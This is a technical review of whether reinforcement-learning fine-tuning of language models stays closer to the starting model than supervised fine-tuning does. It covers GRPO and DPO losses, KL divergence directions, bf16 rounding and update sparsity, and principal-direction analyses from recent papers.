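# Does reinforcement learning fine-tuning stay closer to the starting model than supervised fine-tuning?

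## How the two kinds of fine-tuning work and how distance from the starting model is measured

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing neural network to a particular use. This report concerns large language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assign a probability to every possible next token. Developers fine-tune them in two main ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of answers written by people or by another model. Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model write its own answers, scores them with a reward, and raises the probability of those that scored well. Both methods begin with a starting model, π0, and produce a changed model, π.

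In 2025 several research groups reported that reinforcement learning (RL) leaves a model closer to its starting point than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does, even when both reach the same skill at the new task, and that the model loses less of its older abilities. Work from 2026 disputes the explanation and part of the finding. Part of the difficulty is that "closer" can mean several things. Two models can have similar weights (the numbers that training adjusts), give similar probabilities to the same answers, represent text internally in similar ways, or do equally well on tasks that weren't part of the fine-tuning. None of these guarantees the others, so whether RL stays closer than SFT may depend on which one is measured.

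### The two losses

Training adjusts the weights so as to lower a number, the loss. Let x be a prompt, y a complete answer, and π(y|x) the probability that the model gives to that answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, write the two losses in a form that makes them easy to compare:

L_SFT = −E[ log π(y|x) ], with x from D and y from π_β

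L_RL = −E[ A(x,y) · log π(y|x) ], with x from D and y from π

E stands for an average, D for the set of training prompts, and π_β for the source of the given answers. A(x,y) is the advantage, which measures how much better the answer scored than the model's other answers to the same prompt. The gradient calculation treats the sampled answers as fixed and differentiates only log π. An RL step therefore amounts to a weighted SFT step on text the model has just written, with some of the weights negative.

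Averaged over many samples, SFT weights each answer in proportion to π_β(y|x), its probability in the training data, while RL weights it in proportion to π(y|x)·A(x,y), its probability under the current model times its advantage. Suppose the model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing an excellent answer. If a person has written that answer into the training set, SFT trains on it with full weight, however low the model's probability of producing it. RL will almost certainly never sample it, so RL won't learn from that answer. Data sampled from the current model are called on-policy, and data from any other source are called off-policy. Much of the argument that RL stays closer to the starting model starts from this difference in training data.

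### One step of GRPO

A common way to compute the advantage is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Take a mathematics prompt and eight sampled answers, three of them correct. The reward is a verifiable one, meaning that a rule or checker computes it, here by comparing the final result with the known solution. The eight rewards are then three ones and five zeros. Their mean is 0.375 and their standard deviation about 0.484. GRPO sets

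A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

which comes to about +1.29 for each correct answer and −0.77 for each wrong one. The positive and negative weights balance, since three times 1.29 equals five times 0.77.

Every token is then assigned the advantage of the answer it belongs to. The step raises the log-probability of each token in the three correct answers and lowers it for each token in the five wrong ones. The original version first averages over the tokens in each answer, so a token in a long answer counts for less than one in a short answer.

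GRPO also limits how far repeated updates on the same eight answers can push a token's probability. It multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability at the time of sampling. A token in a correct answer stops contributing to the gradient once this ratio rises above 1 + ε, and a token in a wrong answer stops once it falls below 1 − ε. *DeepSeekMath* updated the model only once per round of sampling, so the ratio stayed at 1 and the limit never took effect.

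How much the model learns from a prompt depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no gradient. According to Lambert (2026) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many developers therefore keep only the prompts that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. If only one of the eight answers is correct, it gets an advantage of +2.65. Dividing by the standard deviation inflates this number, and a variant called Dr. GRPO skips that step. In the three-of-eight case, Dr. GRPO gives correct answers +0.625 and wrong ones −0.375. Shenfeld and colleagues used this variant in their language-model experiments, which matters when comparing step sizes across papers.

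### What else differs between the methods

Besides the source of the answers, which gets most of the attention, ordinary SFT and RL runs differ in other ways, any of which might affect how far the model ends up from the starting model.

One difference is that GRPO uses negative examples, directly lowering the probability of wrong answers. In SFT, other answers lose probability only because the total must stay at 1. To separate the effect of negative examples from the effect of the data's source, Shenfeld and colleagues included an objective called 1–0 Reinforce, which weights correct answers by 1 and wrong ones by 0. In the example above, it would train on the three correct answers and ignore the other five, which is SFT on the model's own correct answers.

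The two methods also differ in how much feedback they give per answer. For a 500-token answer, SFT supplies 500 targets, one for each token. RL with a reward for the final result supplies one number and applies it equally to all 500 tokens, so training on a failed solution makes a correct line of algebra less likely along with the mistake. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant with a reward for each reasoning step.

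The learning rate scales the size of each update. Lambert gives 1×10⁻⁵ for the SFT stage of the open model OLMo 2 and 5×10⁻⁵ to 8×10⁻⁵ for its successor, Olmo 3. The GRPO run in *DeepSeekMath* used 1×10⁻⁶, at least ten times less. The models and batch sizes differ, so the gap shows only what practitioners tend to do. Research comparisons often narrow this gap on purpose. Shenfeld and colleagues tried rates from 1×10⁻⁵ to 9×10⁻⁵ for SFT and from 1×10⁻⁵ to 5×10⁻⁵ for RL. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) lists one rate per model without distinguishing the methods: 1×10⁻⁴ for the two small models and 5×10⁻⁶ for the two larger ones.

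Finally, many RL objectives include an explicit penalty for leaving a reference model, of the form β·KL(π‖π_ref). KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* used β = 0.04 and Chen and colleagues used 0.05. Shenfeld and colleagues used no penalty, and Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models have dropped it to let the model explore further. If a run with the penalty ends near π0, that is only weak evidence that RL naturally stays there. The reference model also need not be π0. The iterative version of GRPO resets it to the current model at the start of each round, so after the first round the penalty measures distance from a more recent model instead of from π0.

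### Methods in between

Several common methods share one feature with SFT and another with RL. *DeepSeekMath* describes these methods and SFT with a single formula, in which the gradient is an average of ∇log π over some source of answers, with each token weighted by a coefficient. SFT takes its answers from a dataset and sets the coefficient to 1. The other methods change the source, the coefficient or both.

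In rejection sampling, the starting model generates several answers to each prompt, a reward model or checker is used to select the good ones, and the model is then trained on those with ordinary SFT. The data are on-policy at the first step and become less so as the model moves away from the checkpoint that generated them. This fits the experiments in *DeepSeekMath*, where a version that draws new answers from the current model did about as well as the ordinary one early in training and clearly better later. Chen and colleagues call the one-time version Self-SFT, and also test Iterative-SFT, which draws new answers at the start of each epoch (one pass through the data).

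Direct preference optimization (DPO) keeps the negative examples but gives up the fresh sampling. Its data are pairs, collected beforehand, of a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r to the same prompt. In the form that Lambert gives, with the starting model as the reference, the loss is

L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β·log(π(y_c|x)/π0(y_c|x)) − β·log(π(y_r|x)/π0(y_r|x)) ) ]

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each logarithm records how much more likely an answer has become since the start, and the loss falls as the chosen answer gains on the rejected one. Only the difference counts. Both answers can therefore lose probability, as Lambert notes they often do, provided that the rejected one loses more. The lost probability has to go somewhere, possibly to answers that appear nowhere in the dataset. So although π0 stands in the formula, DPO does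 not hold the model near π0 in every direction.

| Method | Who writes the answers | When | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | People or another model | Before training | Not used |
| Rejection sampling (Self-SFT) | Starting model | Before training | Discarded |
| Iterative-SFT | Current model | Each epoch | Discarded |
| 1–0 Reinforce | Current model | Each step | Weight 0 |
| DPO | Starting model or other models | Before training | Pushed down relative to the chosen answer |
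| GRPO | Current model | Each step | Pushed down |

### Distance in weights and in representations

The most direct measure compares the model's weights before and after fine-tuning. Let θ0 be the list of all weights in π0 and θ the list in π. The weight-change norm, ‖θ − θ0‖, is the length of the difference between them, usually computed as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Shenfeld and colleagues also tried the sum of absolute changes, the spectral norm (the largest factor by which the change in a weight matrix can stretch an input), and a version that counts changes more heavily for weights that affect the model's outputs more.

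Update sparsity is the share of weights whose stored value is the same after training as before, within a stated tolerance. It is separate from the norm, since a run can change every weight slightly or change one weight in a thousand by a lot. Sparsity depends on the number format as well as the training method. Most models are held in memory in bf16, a 16-bit format with two to three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, neighboring bf16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so adding 0.000001 to a weight of 0.02 and rounding gives back the old value. If the training software keeps a more precise copy of the weights, such steps can add up until the rounded value changes, but without that copy they are lost.

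Researchers compare two models' internal representations by checking whether both place the same texts close together. Shenfeld and colleagues did this with random Wikipedia paragraphs, scoring each fine-tuned model's agreement with the starting model on a scale where 1 means full agreement. At similar accuracy on the new task, the RL model scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56. Because the paragraphs were unrelated to the training task, this comparison is more informative than one on training prompts would be.

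### Distance in outputs

KL divergence comes in two directions, and the difference matters for nearly every argument about closeness:

Base-to-tuned KL: KL(π0‖π) = E[ log(π0(y|x)/π(y|x)) ], with y from π0

Tuned-to-base KL: KL(π‖π0) = E[ log(π(y|x)/π0(y|x)) ], with y from π

Both KL divergences are zero if the models agree exactly. Suppose that a prompt has two possible answers, that π0 gives each half the time, and that π gives the first 99% of the time and the second 1%. With natural logarithms, base-to-tuned KL is 1.61 and tuned-to-base KL is 0.64. If π never gives the second answer, base-to-tuned KL becomes infinite, while tuned-to-base KL rises only to 0.69. Swapping the two models, so that π0 strongly favors one answer and π gives the rare one half the time, also swaps the two KL values. Base-to-tuned KL therefore penalizes dropping answers the starting model used to give, while tuned-to-base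 KL penalizes adopting answers it rarely gave. The penalty in GRPO has the tuned-to-base form.

A KL figure is hard to interpret without knowing which prompts it was measured on. Researchers usually use prompts from the new task, since nobody can list everything a language model could do before fine-tuning. The divergence for a whole answer is summed over its tokens, so long answers tend to produce large numbers. Chen and colleagues estimated base-to-tuned KL from 100 examples per task and got values from 0.4 to over 1,000. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, one of their starting models reached 70.6 after GRPO and 1,254.7 after SFT. The same starting model reached 61.1 after SFT on an instruction-following task, but this doesn't show that GRPO moved the model further than SFT, because the 61.1 and 70.6 were measured on different tasks.

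Papers use "forward KL" for different quantities. Shenfeld and colleagues use it for KL(π0‖π), the divergence from the starting model to the tuned one. Chen and colleagues use it for KL(π*‖π), where π* is an ideal model for the new task and π0 does not appear. Their term describes the training objective. Minimizing the SFT loss on answers from π* is the same as minimizing KL(π*‖π), because the two differ by a constant. RL with a KL penalty instead minimizes the "reverse" KL, KL(π‖π*), where π* is now the starting model reweighted toward high rewards. Without the penalty, RL no longer matches this objective. This report uses "forward" (target to model) and "reverse" (model to target) only for such objectives, and calls distances from the starting model "base-to-tuned" or "tuned-to-base".

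"Base" in those two names means only the model that the run started from, which has often already learned to follow instructions through SFT and sometimes RL. *DeepSeekMath* started its RL from an instruction-tuned model, Shenfeld and colleagues started their language-model runs from the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B, and all four of Chen and colleagues' starting models were instruction-tuned. When a run starts from such a model, the measured distance doesn't include the changes that earlier tuning made to the pretrained network.

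### Distance in behavior

Forgetting is the loss of accuracy on tasks other than the one the model is being trained on. Chen and colleagues define it as the average drop in accuracy across a set of other tasks, so a negative value means that the model improved on average. This average can hide losses, since a ten-point drop in coding and a ten-point gain in general knowledge cancel out. A drop can also overstate how much the model has lost. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that a model that has learned the answer format of its new task may fail an old test only because it uses the wrong format.

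A fair comparison must also hold the gain on the new task fixed, because a run can avoid forgetting simply by learning nothing. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore train dozens of models with different settings and compare the best trade-offs each method reaches between learning the new task and forgetting.

Out-of-distribution generalization is how well a model does the task it was trained on when the rules or inputs change. Lambert describes a test based on a card game in which the model must combine the values of four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. A model can do badly on this test without forgetting how to do other tasks, or do well on it despite having forgotten some.

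### The lazy regime

If fine-tuning barely moves the weights, it is tempting to treat its effect as a simple linear correction. Let f(θ) be the model's output on some input, say the score of an answer before the model turns scores into probabilities. Training is in the lazy regime if, throughout the run,

f(θ) ≈ f(θ0) + ∇f(θ0)·(θ − θ0)

The gradient ∇f(θ0) measures how much the output responds to a small change in each weight. The approximation holds only if the gradient stays nearly constant as the weights move. The output is then linear in the weights, though it can still be a complicated function of the prompt.

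Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, gave the phenomenon its name. Any smooth model follows its linear approximation at the very beginning of training, they note, and the lazy case is the one where it keeps doing so until training stops. They require the loss to fall substantially while the gradient of the output hardly changes. For a squared-error loss with target output y*, a sufficient condition is that

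κ = ‖f(θ0) − y*‖ · ‖∇²f(θ0)‖ / ‖∇f(θ0)‖²

is far below 1. Here ∇²f is the curvature, the rate at which the gradient itself changes. What counts is how far the output has to go and how curved the function is, relative to how strongly the output responds to the weights. The size of the weight movement does not appear on its own. Nor does the size of the network, and *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) stresses that even infinitely wide networks need not train lazily.

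A model with two weights, a and b, illustrates this. Let f(a, b) = 10,000·a·b be the score of a correct answer minus that of a wrong one, where the factor of 10,000 stands in for the rest of a network. At a = 0.01 and b = 0, f is 0 and both answers are equally likely. Raising each weight by 0.02 gives a weight-change norm of only 0.028, but it raises f to 6 and the probability of the correct answer from 50% to 99.8%. The linear approximation predicts an f of only 2, or a probability of 88%, because it doesn't account for the gradient changing from (0, 100) to (200, 300). With 6 as the target for f, κ is 6.

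If the model starts instead at a = 1 and b = 0, raising b by 0.0006 brings f to 6, exactly as the linear formula predicts, and κ is 0.0006. The outputs change as much as before, but this time lazily. If a goes from 0.01 to 5 while b stays at 0, the weights move more than 170 times as far as in the first case, but f does not change and the KL divergence is zero in both directions.

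## The view that reinforcement learning changes only a small part of the network

The strongest claim about closeness in weights is that RL leaves most of a network exactly as it was. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that between 68.5% and 96.0% of a model's weights had the same stored value before and after RL, compared with only 6% to 15% for SFT. If RL changes only a small subnetwork, that could help explain why a model keeps its older abilities and could make training cheaper. Later studies also found more unchanged weights after RL than after SFT, but traced much of the difference to the way computers round weights.

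### What the released models show

Mukherjee and colleagues took published models from Hugging Face and compared their weights just before and just after a training stage. They counted a weight as unchanged if its two bf16 values differed by at most 0.00001. Because this comparison required no training, it could include models that few laboratories could afford to train. One was DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with GRPO for about 8,000 steps, starting directly from a pretrained model. Even after that many steps, 86.0% of its weights were unchanged.

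The study counts seven algorithms as RL. In three of them the model writes new answers during training: GRPO, its predecessor PPO, and PRIME, which adds rewards for the steps of a solution. The other four, DPO and its relatives KTO, ORPO and SimPO, use answers collected beforehand. Updates were sparse in the released models for all seven algorithms, so the sparsity can't depend on sampling from the current model at every step.

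| Algorithm and model | New answers during training | Unchanged within 0.00001 | Unchanged within 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, DeepSeekMath 7B | Yes | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| PPO, Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | Yes | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| PRIME, Eurus-2 7B | Yes | 77.0% | 75.3% |
| DPO, Tulu 3 8B | No | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| DPO, Tulu 3 70B | No | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| KTO, Eurus 7B | No | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| ORPO, Mistral 7B | No | 76.9% | 73.2% |
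| SimPO, Llama 3 8B | No | 86.5% | 79.5% |

The last column, from the paper's appendix, uses a tolerance so small that the comparison is almost exact. This hardly changes the GRPO model's figure, but the KTO model's falls from 96%, the top of the published range, to 72%, and the PPO model's falls from 81% to 52%. Across the twelve models in the appendix, the stricter figures range from about 50% to 88%.

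The changed weights were spread across the network, with a similar share in nearly every weight matrix. The exception was the layer-normalization weights, which rescale signals inside the network and hardly changed. The updates were also close to full rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it can act on, and the RL updates had more than 99% of the highest possible rank on average. By contrast, LoRA, a popular method for efficient fine-tuning, forces every update to have a low rank. The high rank is limited evidence about RL in particular, because scattered changes to individual entries of a matrix almost always give it full rank, and Shenfeld and colleagues found full-rank updates for every algorithm they tried, including SFT.

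### Retraining only the weights that changed

Retraining gave better evidence for a subnetwork. Mukherjee and colleagues recorded which weights had changed by the end of a run, then repeated the run from the starting model with the same data and settings, but with all the other weights frozen. With both DPO and PRIME, the retrained model did slightly better than the model from the first run. The DPO model averaged 41.9% on five tests, compared with 40.3%, and the PRIME model scored 72.2% on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 69.8%.

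Most weights also matched between the retrained and original models, 94.0% for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME. Most of these matches come from the experiment's design, because the repeat run froze every weight that hadn't changed in the original run. With a looser tolerance of 0.0001, all the weights matched. But both runs used a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁷. At that rate, a weight typically needs about 200 steps in the same direction to move 0.0001, so many weights that had clearly changed could still count as matching.

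Different runs also tended to change the same weights. Two DPO runs that differed only in their random seed each changed 36.7% of the weights. About 60% of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 36.7% if the weights were chosen at random. When the data, seed and algorithm all differed, 59% of the weights that changed under DPO also changed under PRIME, compared with 23% expected by chance.

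### Familiar and unfamiliar answers

Mukherjee and colleagues then looked for the cause and found that neither a KL penalty nor gradient clipping, which caps the overall size of the gradient at each step, made much difference. A variant of GRPO left 69.8% of the weights unchanged with the KL penalty and 68.8% without it.

More of the weights seemed to stay unchanged when the training answers were familiar to the model. Rejection-sampled SFT, which trains the model on its own correct answers, left about 90% of the weights unchanged. RAFT++, which keeps drawing new answers as the model changes, left 69.4% unchanged. DPO gave sparse updates in models that had already been through SFT on similar data, but left only about 7% of the weights unchanged when the answers were unfamiliar. Mukherjee and colleagues conjectured that the main cause of sparse updates is training on answers close to those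 the model would give anyway. They were tentative because some of the comparisons rely on models that other groups had trained and several factors may interact.

Two members of the original group proposed a mechanism in a follow-up, Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*. For each weight they compute a number F, the diagonal Fisher information. It is the average squared response of the log-probability of the model's own answers to a small change in that weight. They prove that the expected gradient g for the weight obeys

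|g| ≤ s · √F

where s depends on the training method. In RL with rewards of 0 and 1, s measures the spread of the rewards and can't exceed 0.5, before any rescaling of the advantages. In SFT, s depends on how much more common the answers are in the training data than in the model's own output. If the only given answer to a prompt has a one-in-a-million chance under the model, s is about 1,000. A weight with a small F must therefore have a small expected gradient in RL, while in SFT on unfamiliar answers the bound leaves room for a much larger one.

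To test whether F identifies useful weights, Zhang and colleagues selected the weights with the highest F before training and froze the rest. Qwen3-1.7B-Base achieved 85% of the improvement in mathematics that full RL training produced with only 0.1% of its weights trainable, and 99% with 5% trainable. Random selections of the same size did much worse. This is stronger evidence than the original retraining because it doesn't use a finished run to decide which weights to train. But ordinary RL may still change other weights, even if training a small set is enough. The experiments also covered only RL and on-policy distillation, so they don't show that SFT needs more weights.

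### How rounding hides small updates

The argument that reinforcement learning trains only a subnetwork assumes that a weight played no part in training if its stored value is the same before and after. One objection is that most of these weights did receive updates, but the updates were too small to change the stored values after rounding to bf16.

Neighboring bf16 values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight stored as 0.02 keeps that stored value until its exact value has moved by half the gap, about 0.00006.

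How long this takes depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Most developers of language models use Adam, which divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the typical size of that gradient. The size mostly cancels out, so a weight whose gradient keeps the same sign moves by about one learning rate per step. At a learning rate of 1×10⁻⁶, the weight near 0.02 needs about 60 such steps before its stored value changes, compared with about 6 at 1×10⁻⁵.

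Gradients rarely keep the same direction for that long. If their direction were random at every step, the distance a weight moves would grow only with the square root of the number of steps. The same weight would then typically need about 3,700 steps at the lower rate and 37 at the higher one.

These numbers assume that the training software keeps a more precise copy of each weight in float32, which has about seven significant digits. Without that copy, training needs a higher learning rate to make up for the updates lost to rounding, according to *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026). The problem isn't specific to RL, and the paper's 16-bit experiments include both SFT and DPO.

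In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of the bf16 values stayed the same from one step to the next, even though about 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient. They measured this in GRPO runs on five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. Large RL systems often train the model on one set of machines and generate its answers on another, so they have to keep sending the new weights between them. Sending only the values that changed saves a great deal of bandwidth.

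The size of the weights accounts for the gap. The median weight in these models is between 0.010 and 0.018. At the learning rate of 3×10⁻⁶ that Miahi and Belilovsky used, a typical step changes the stored value only for weights smaller than about 0.0008, and 95% to 98% of the weights are larger than that. In a run that kept a float32 copy of the weights, more than 99.4% of the bf16 values still stayed the same at each step, because the small changes took many steps to add up.

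The 99% figure is for a single step, so it isn't comparable with the 68.5% to 96.0% that Mukherjee and colleagues found over whole runs. As the learning rate rose from zero to its full value over the first 20 steps, the share of values left unchanged in each step fell, reaching its lowest point at about step 20. It then partly recovered, which Miahi and Belilovsky attribute to Adam's running averages settling down. Runs with higher learning rates also changed more values.

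### The same training in other number formats

If rounding causes the sparsity, a more precise format should remove it. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in float32, and the models performed identically but their updates were no longer sparse. This is the most direct evidence against the subnetwork view, because RL worked just as well when it changed the whole network.

*SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared four number formats using GRPO on a Qwen model with 30 billion weights. Each time the system passed on new weights, 99.5% of the float32 values had changed. After rounding, the share was 2.43% in FP16, a 16-bit format with finer steps than bf16, 0.61% in bf16, and 0.07% in the 8-bit format FP8. The training was the same in every case, so the choice of format alone changed the apparent size of the subnetwork more than a thousandfold.

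Hu and colleagues also found that each update left at least 98% of bf16 values unchanged in models with 8 billion to 671 billion weights. Each update still changed some values in nearly every part of the network. Only 5% to 6% of the tensors, the blocks in which a network stores its weights, had no changed values.

By the tenth update, roughly three-quarters of the changed positions had already changed in an earlier one. Rounding may partly explain this repetition and the overlap that Mukherjee and colleagues found between runs. The gaps between bf16 values are narrower near zero, so small weights are likely to change first whatever the training data. The chance level that Mukherjee and colleagues used for comparison doesn't account for this because it treats all weights as equally likely to change.

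The rounding explanation is also consistent with the retraining experiment. If a weight's exact value never moves far enough to change its bf16 value, every bf16 calculation uses the same number whether or not the weight is frozen, so freezing it should make little difference to the result. Some weights did change during the PRIME run and then return to their old values, but these were only about 8% of the total.

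### Counting again with a better test

Even if rounding explains why a stored value stays the same, RL might still leave more values unchanged than SFT does. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, counted again with a test designed for bf16. A fixed tolerance of 0.00001 can miss real changes in small weights. For example, a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 would count as unchanged, although more than a hundred bf16 values separate the two. Zhu and colleagues instead call a weight unchanged if

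|w_after − w_before| ≤ 0.001 · max(|w_before|, |w_after|)

Neighboring bf16 values of ordinary size differ by more than 0.39%, so a weight passes this test only if its stored value is unchanged.

By this measure, RL left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged and SFT left 0.6% to 19%. The RL figures extend much lower than those of Mukherjee and colleagues, but the two ranges still don't overlap. The most informative comparisons are between models with the same starting point:

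| Starting model | Training | Data | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | SFT | Mathematics and code | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | GRPO | Mathematics | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | SFT | Mathematics | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | GRPO | Mathematics | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO | Mathematics | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO | Code | 45.5% and 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO, long run | Mixed | 38.4% |
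| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Reinforce++, long run | Mixed | 36.3% |

In many other comparisons, SFT starts from a pretrained model and RL starts from the resulting SFT model. The second stage might need smaller changes whichever method it used. The difference remains large in the Qwen3 pairs, which avoid this problem. But Zhu and colleagues used the models as their developers released them, so the learning rates, training answers and numbers of steps may all differ.

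The two RL models with the fewest unchanged weights were trained the longest. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also found that the share of unchanged weights gradually fell during PPO training of models with 1 billion and 4 billion weights, as one would expect if small updates slowly add up. But in the PRIME run that Mukherjee and colleagues followed, the share leveled off at around 80%, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero still had 86% of its weights unchanged after 8,000 steps. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is far larger than the other models, and Mukherjee and colleagues found that larger models in the same family tended to have sparser updates.

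Zhu and colleagues also raised the learning rate in RL, and most of the sparsity disappeared. They still argue that rounding can't be the whole explanation, because their software accumulates updates in float32. They suggest that the structure of the pretrained weights also keeps the changes small in particular places.

A rough calculation weakens this argument for runs of ordinary length. One of the runs, on a 7-billion-weight model, made 1,200 updates at a learning rate of 1×10⁻⁶. Steps in random directions would move a weight by only about 0.000035 in total, too little to change a stored value near 0.02. Many weights would stay the same even if the pretrained structure had no influence. That structure may still have some influence, but sparse changes in a short run are poor evidence of it.

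### The size of the updates

Rounding affects the norm of the weight change less than it affects a count of changed values, because the norm also measures how far each weight moved. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B separately on mathematics, science, logic and code. The average norm was about 7.4 for SFT and 0.03 for GRPO, roughly a 250-fold difference. Under SFT, 93% of the weights moved by more than 0.00001, compared with about 20% under GRPO. Despite its smaller updates, GRPO raised accuracy on the task it was trained on by an average of 6.8 points, compared with 4.0 for SFT.

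The exact ratio may not be reliable. An update with a norm of 0.03 can move at most 9 million weights by more than 0.00001, which is less than 1% of a model with 1.5 billion weights. The norm and the 20% therefore can't both describe the whole model, and the norm is presumably an average over smaller parts of it. Both methods used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adds a trainable low-rank matrix to each of the chosen weight matrices, so the ratio might be different with full fine-tuning.

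*Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) also reports that the norm grows more slowly under RL than under SFT. It attributes this to the advantages shrinking as the model learns the task, while SFT keeps making updates of similar size even after the model has learned its data. This explanation is less convincing for Adam, which cancels out most of a gradual change in gradient size, so smaller advantages needn't lead to much smaller steps.

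The learning rate could instead explain at least part of the gap. RL commonly uses a learning rate ten times lower than SFT, which with Adam makes each step about ten times smaller. Distillation experiments with matched learning rates separate the two explanations more directly than comparisons of released models do.

RL may use lower learning rates because higher ones make it unstable. Miahi and Belilovsky found that this happened above about 5×10⁻⁶. If RL generally needs a low learning rate, its updates will usually be small in practice, even if the objective doesn't directly cause this. But the limit can't be universal, because Shenfeld and colleagues used higher rates in all their RL runs.

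The evidence so far supports the view that RL usually makes smaller updates than SFT, but not that it confines them to a few weights. In float32, nearly every weight changes. A model stored in bf16 shares many exact values with its starting model, which is useful for sending updates between machines. The float32 models in the experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues performed just as well without those exact matches, so the matches probably aren't why RL works.

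## The view that the pretrained weights steer where updates fall

Even if rounding accounts for most unchanged weights, RL might differ from SFT in where its updates fall. Zhu and colleagues argue in *The Path Not Taken* that the structure of a pretrained network steers RL updates away from its most influential parts, whatever the training data, while SFT changes those parts directly. If so, small steps wouldn't be the only way RL preserves the starting model. Their experiments find a pattern in where RL updates fall, but most of them can't separate steering from the effects of small updates and rounding.

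### Principal directions and principal weights

A weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another, and it scales some inputs more than others. For example, the matrix with rows (0.05, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.05) turns the input (1, 1) into (0.06, 0.06), which is 0.06 times the input. It turns (1, −1) into (0.04, −0.04), which is 0.04 times the input. The factors 0.06 and 0.04 are the matrix's singular values, and the two inputs point along its singular directions. The directions with the largest singular values are called the principal directions. A matrix in a language model can have thousands of singular values, and researchers often study the top few hundred.

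Fine-tuning can change the singular values, the directions, or both. Adding 0.001 to all four weights in the example raises the larger singular value to 0.062 and leaves both directions unchanged. Adding 0.001 to the top-left weight and subtracting it from the bottom-right one hardly changes the singular values but turns both directions by 2.9 degrees. Zhu and colleagues measure both changes. Spectral drift is the size of the change in the list of singular values, divided by the size of the original list. It is 2.8% in the first case and 0.1% in the second. Rotation is the angle between the old and new principal directions.

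Principal weights are individual entries of the matrix. They are at the positions where the part of the matrix that acts along the principal directions has its largest entries. In the example, the part that acts along (1, 1) has 0.03 in every position, so the weights of 0.01 rank as high as the weights of 0.05. Principal weights tend to be large, but some are small.

### The three-part theory

The first part of the theory is a bound on the size of each RL step. Zhu and colleagues treat a step as a move toward a version of the current model that gives more probability to high-reward answers. This target is close to the current model, so the KL divergence between the models after and before the step stays below a small bound K. They argue that without a KL penalty, GRPO's limit on probability ratios also keeps this divergence small. Their proof assumes that the limit keeps every ratio within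 its range, but in practice it only removes a token's gradient once the ratio has left the range.

A bound on KL implies a bound on the weights. For a small change Δ in the weights,

KL ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ

where F is now the full Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the model's output probabilities respond to a step in each direction. This sharpness is the curvature. If μ is the smallest curvature among the directions in which the update can move, then ½ΔᵀFΔ is at least ½μ‖Δ‖², and so

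‖Δ‖ ≤ √(2K/μ), approximately.

With K = 0.0001, the weights can move by at most 0.01 if μ = 2, but by up to 1 if μ = 0.0002. So the bound is loose if the update includes even one direction that barely changes the outputs.

The second part concerns location. Two standard theorems limit what a small change ΔW can do to a matrix. No singular value can change by more than ‖ΔW‖, the spectral norm of the change, and the principal directions can rotate only by an angle whose sine is at most

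‖ΔW‖ / γ

where γ is the gap between the last singular value counted as principal and the next one. In the two-by-two example the gap is 0.02 and the second change has a spectral norm of 0.001, so the limit is 0.05, or 2.9 degrees. That change rotates the matrix almost as far as the theorem allows. Zhu and colleagues conclude that RL preserves the pretrained structure and naturally favors directions of low curvature, away from the principal ones.

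In the third part, rounding to bf16 hides the smallest changes, which makes the favored regions stand out.

### What the proofs establish

The KL bound applies to one step, and a run can have thousands. KL grows with the square of the distance moved, so 1,000 identical steps with a KL of 0.000001 each would produce a total KL of about 1. Zhu and colleagues recorded a steady rise in divergence in a run without a KL penalty.

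The weight bound also doesn't depend on rewards or on who wrote the answers. Any sufficiently small step satisfies it, including an SFT step with a low learning rate. The first part of the theory does identify a real difference in the targets, since the answers in an SFT dataset may be very unlikely under the current model. But a single step toward a distant target can be as small as one toward a nearby target. Zhu and colleagues also found nearly unchanged singular values and little rotation after off-policy training with DPO and SimPO, so this result doesn't require on-policy sampling.

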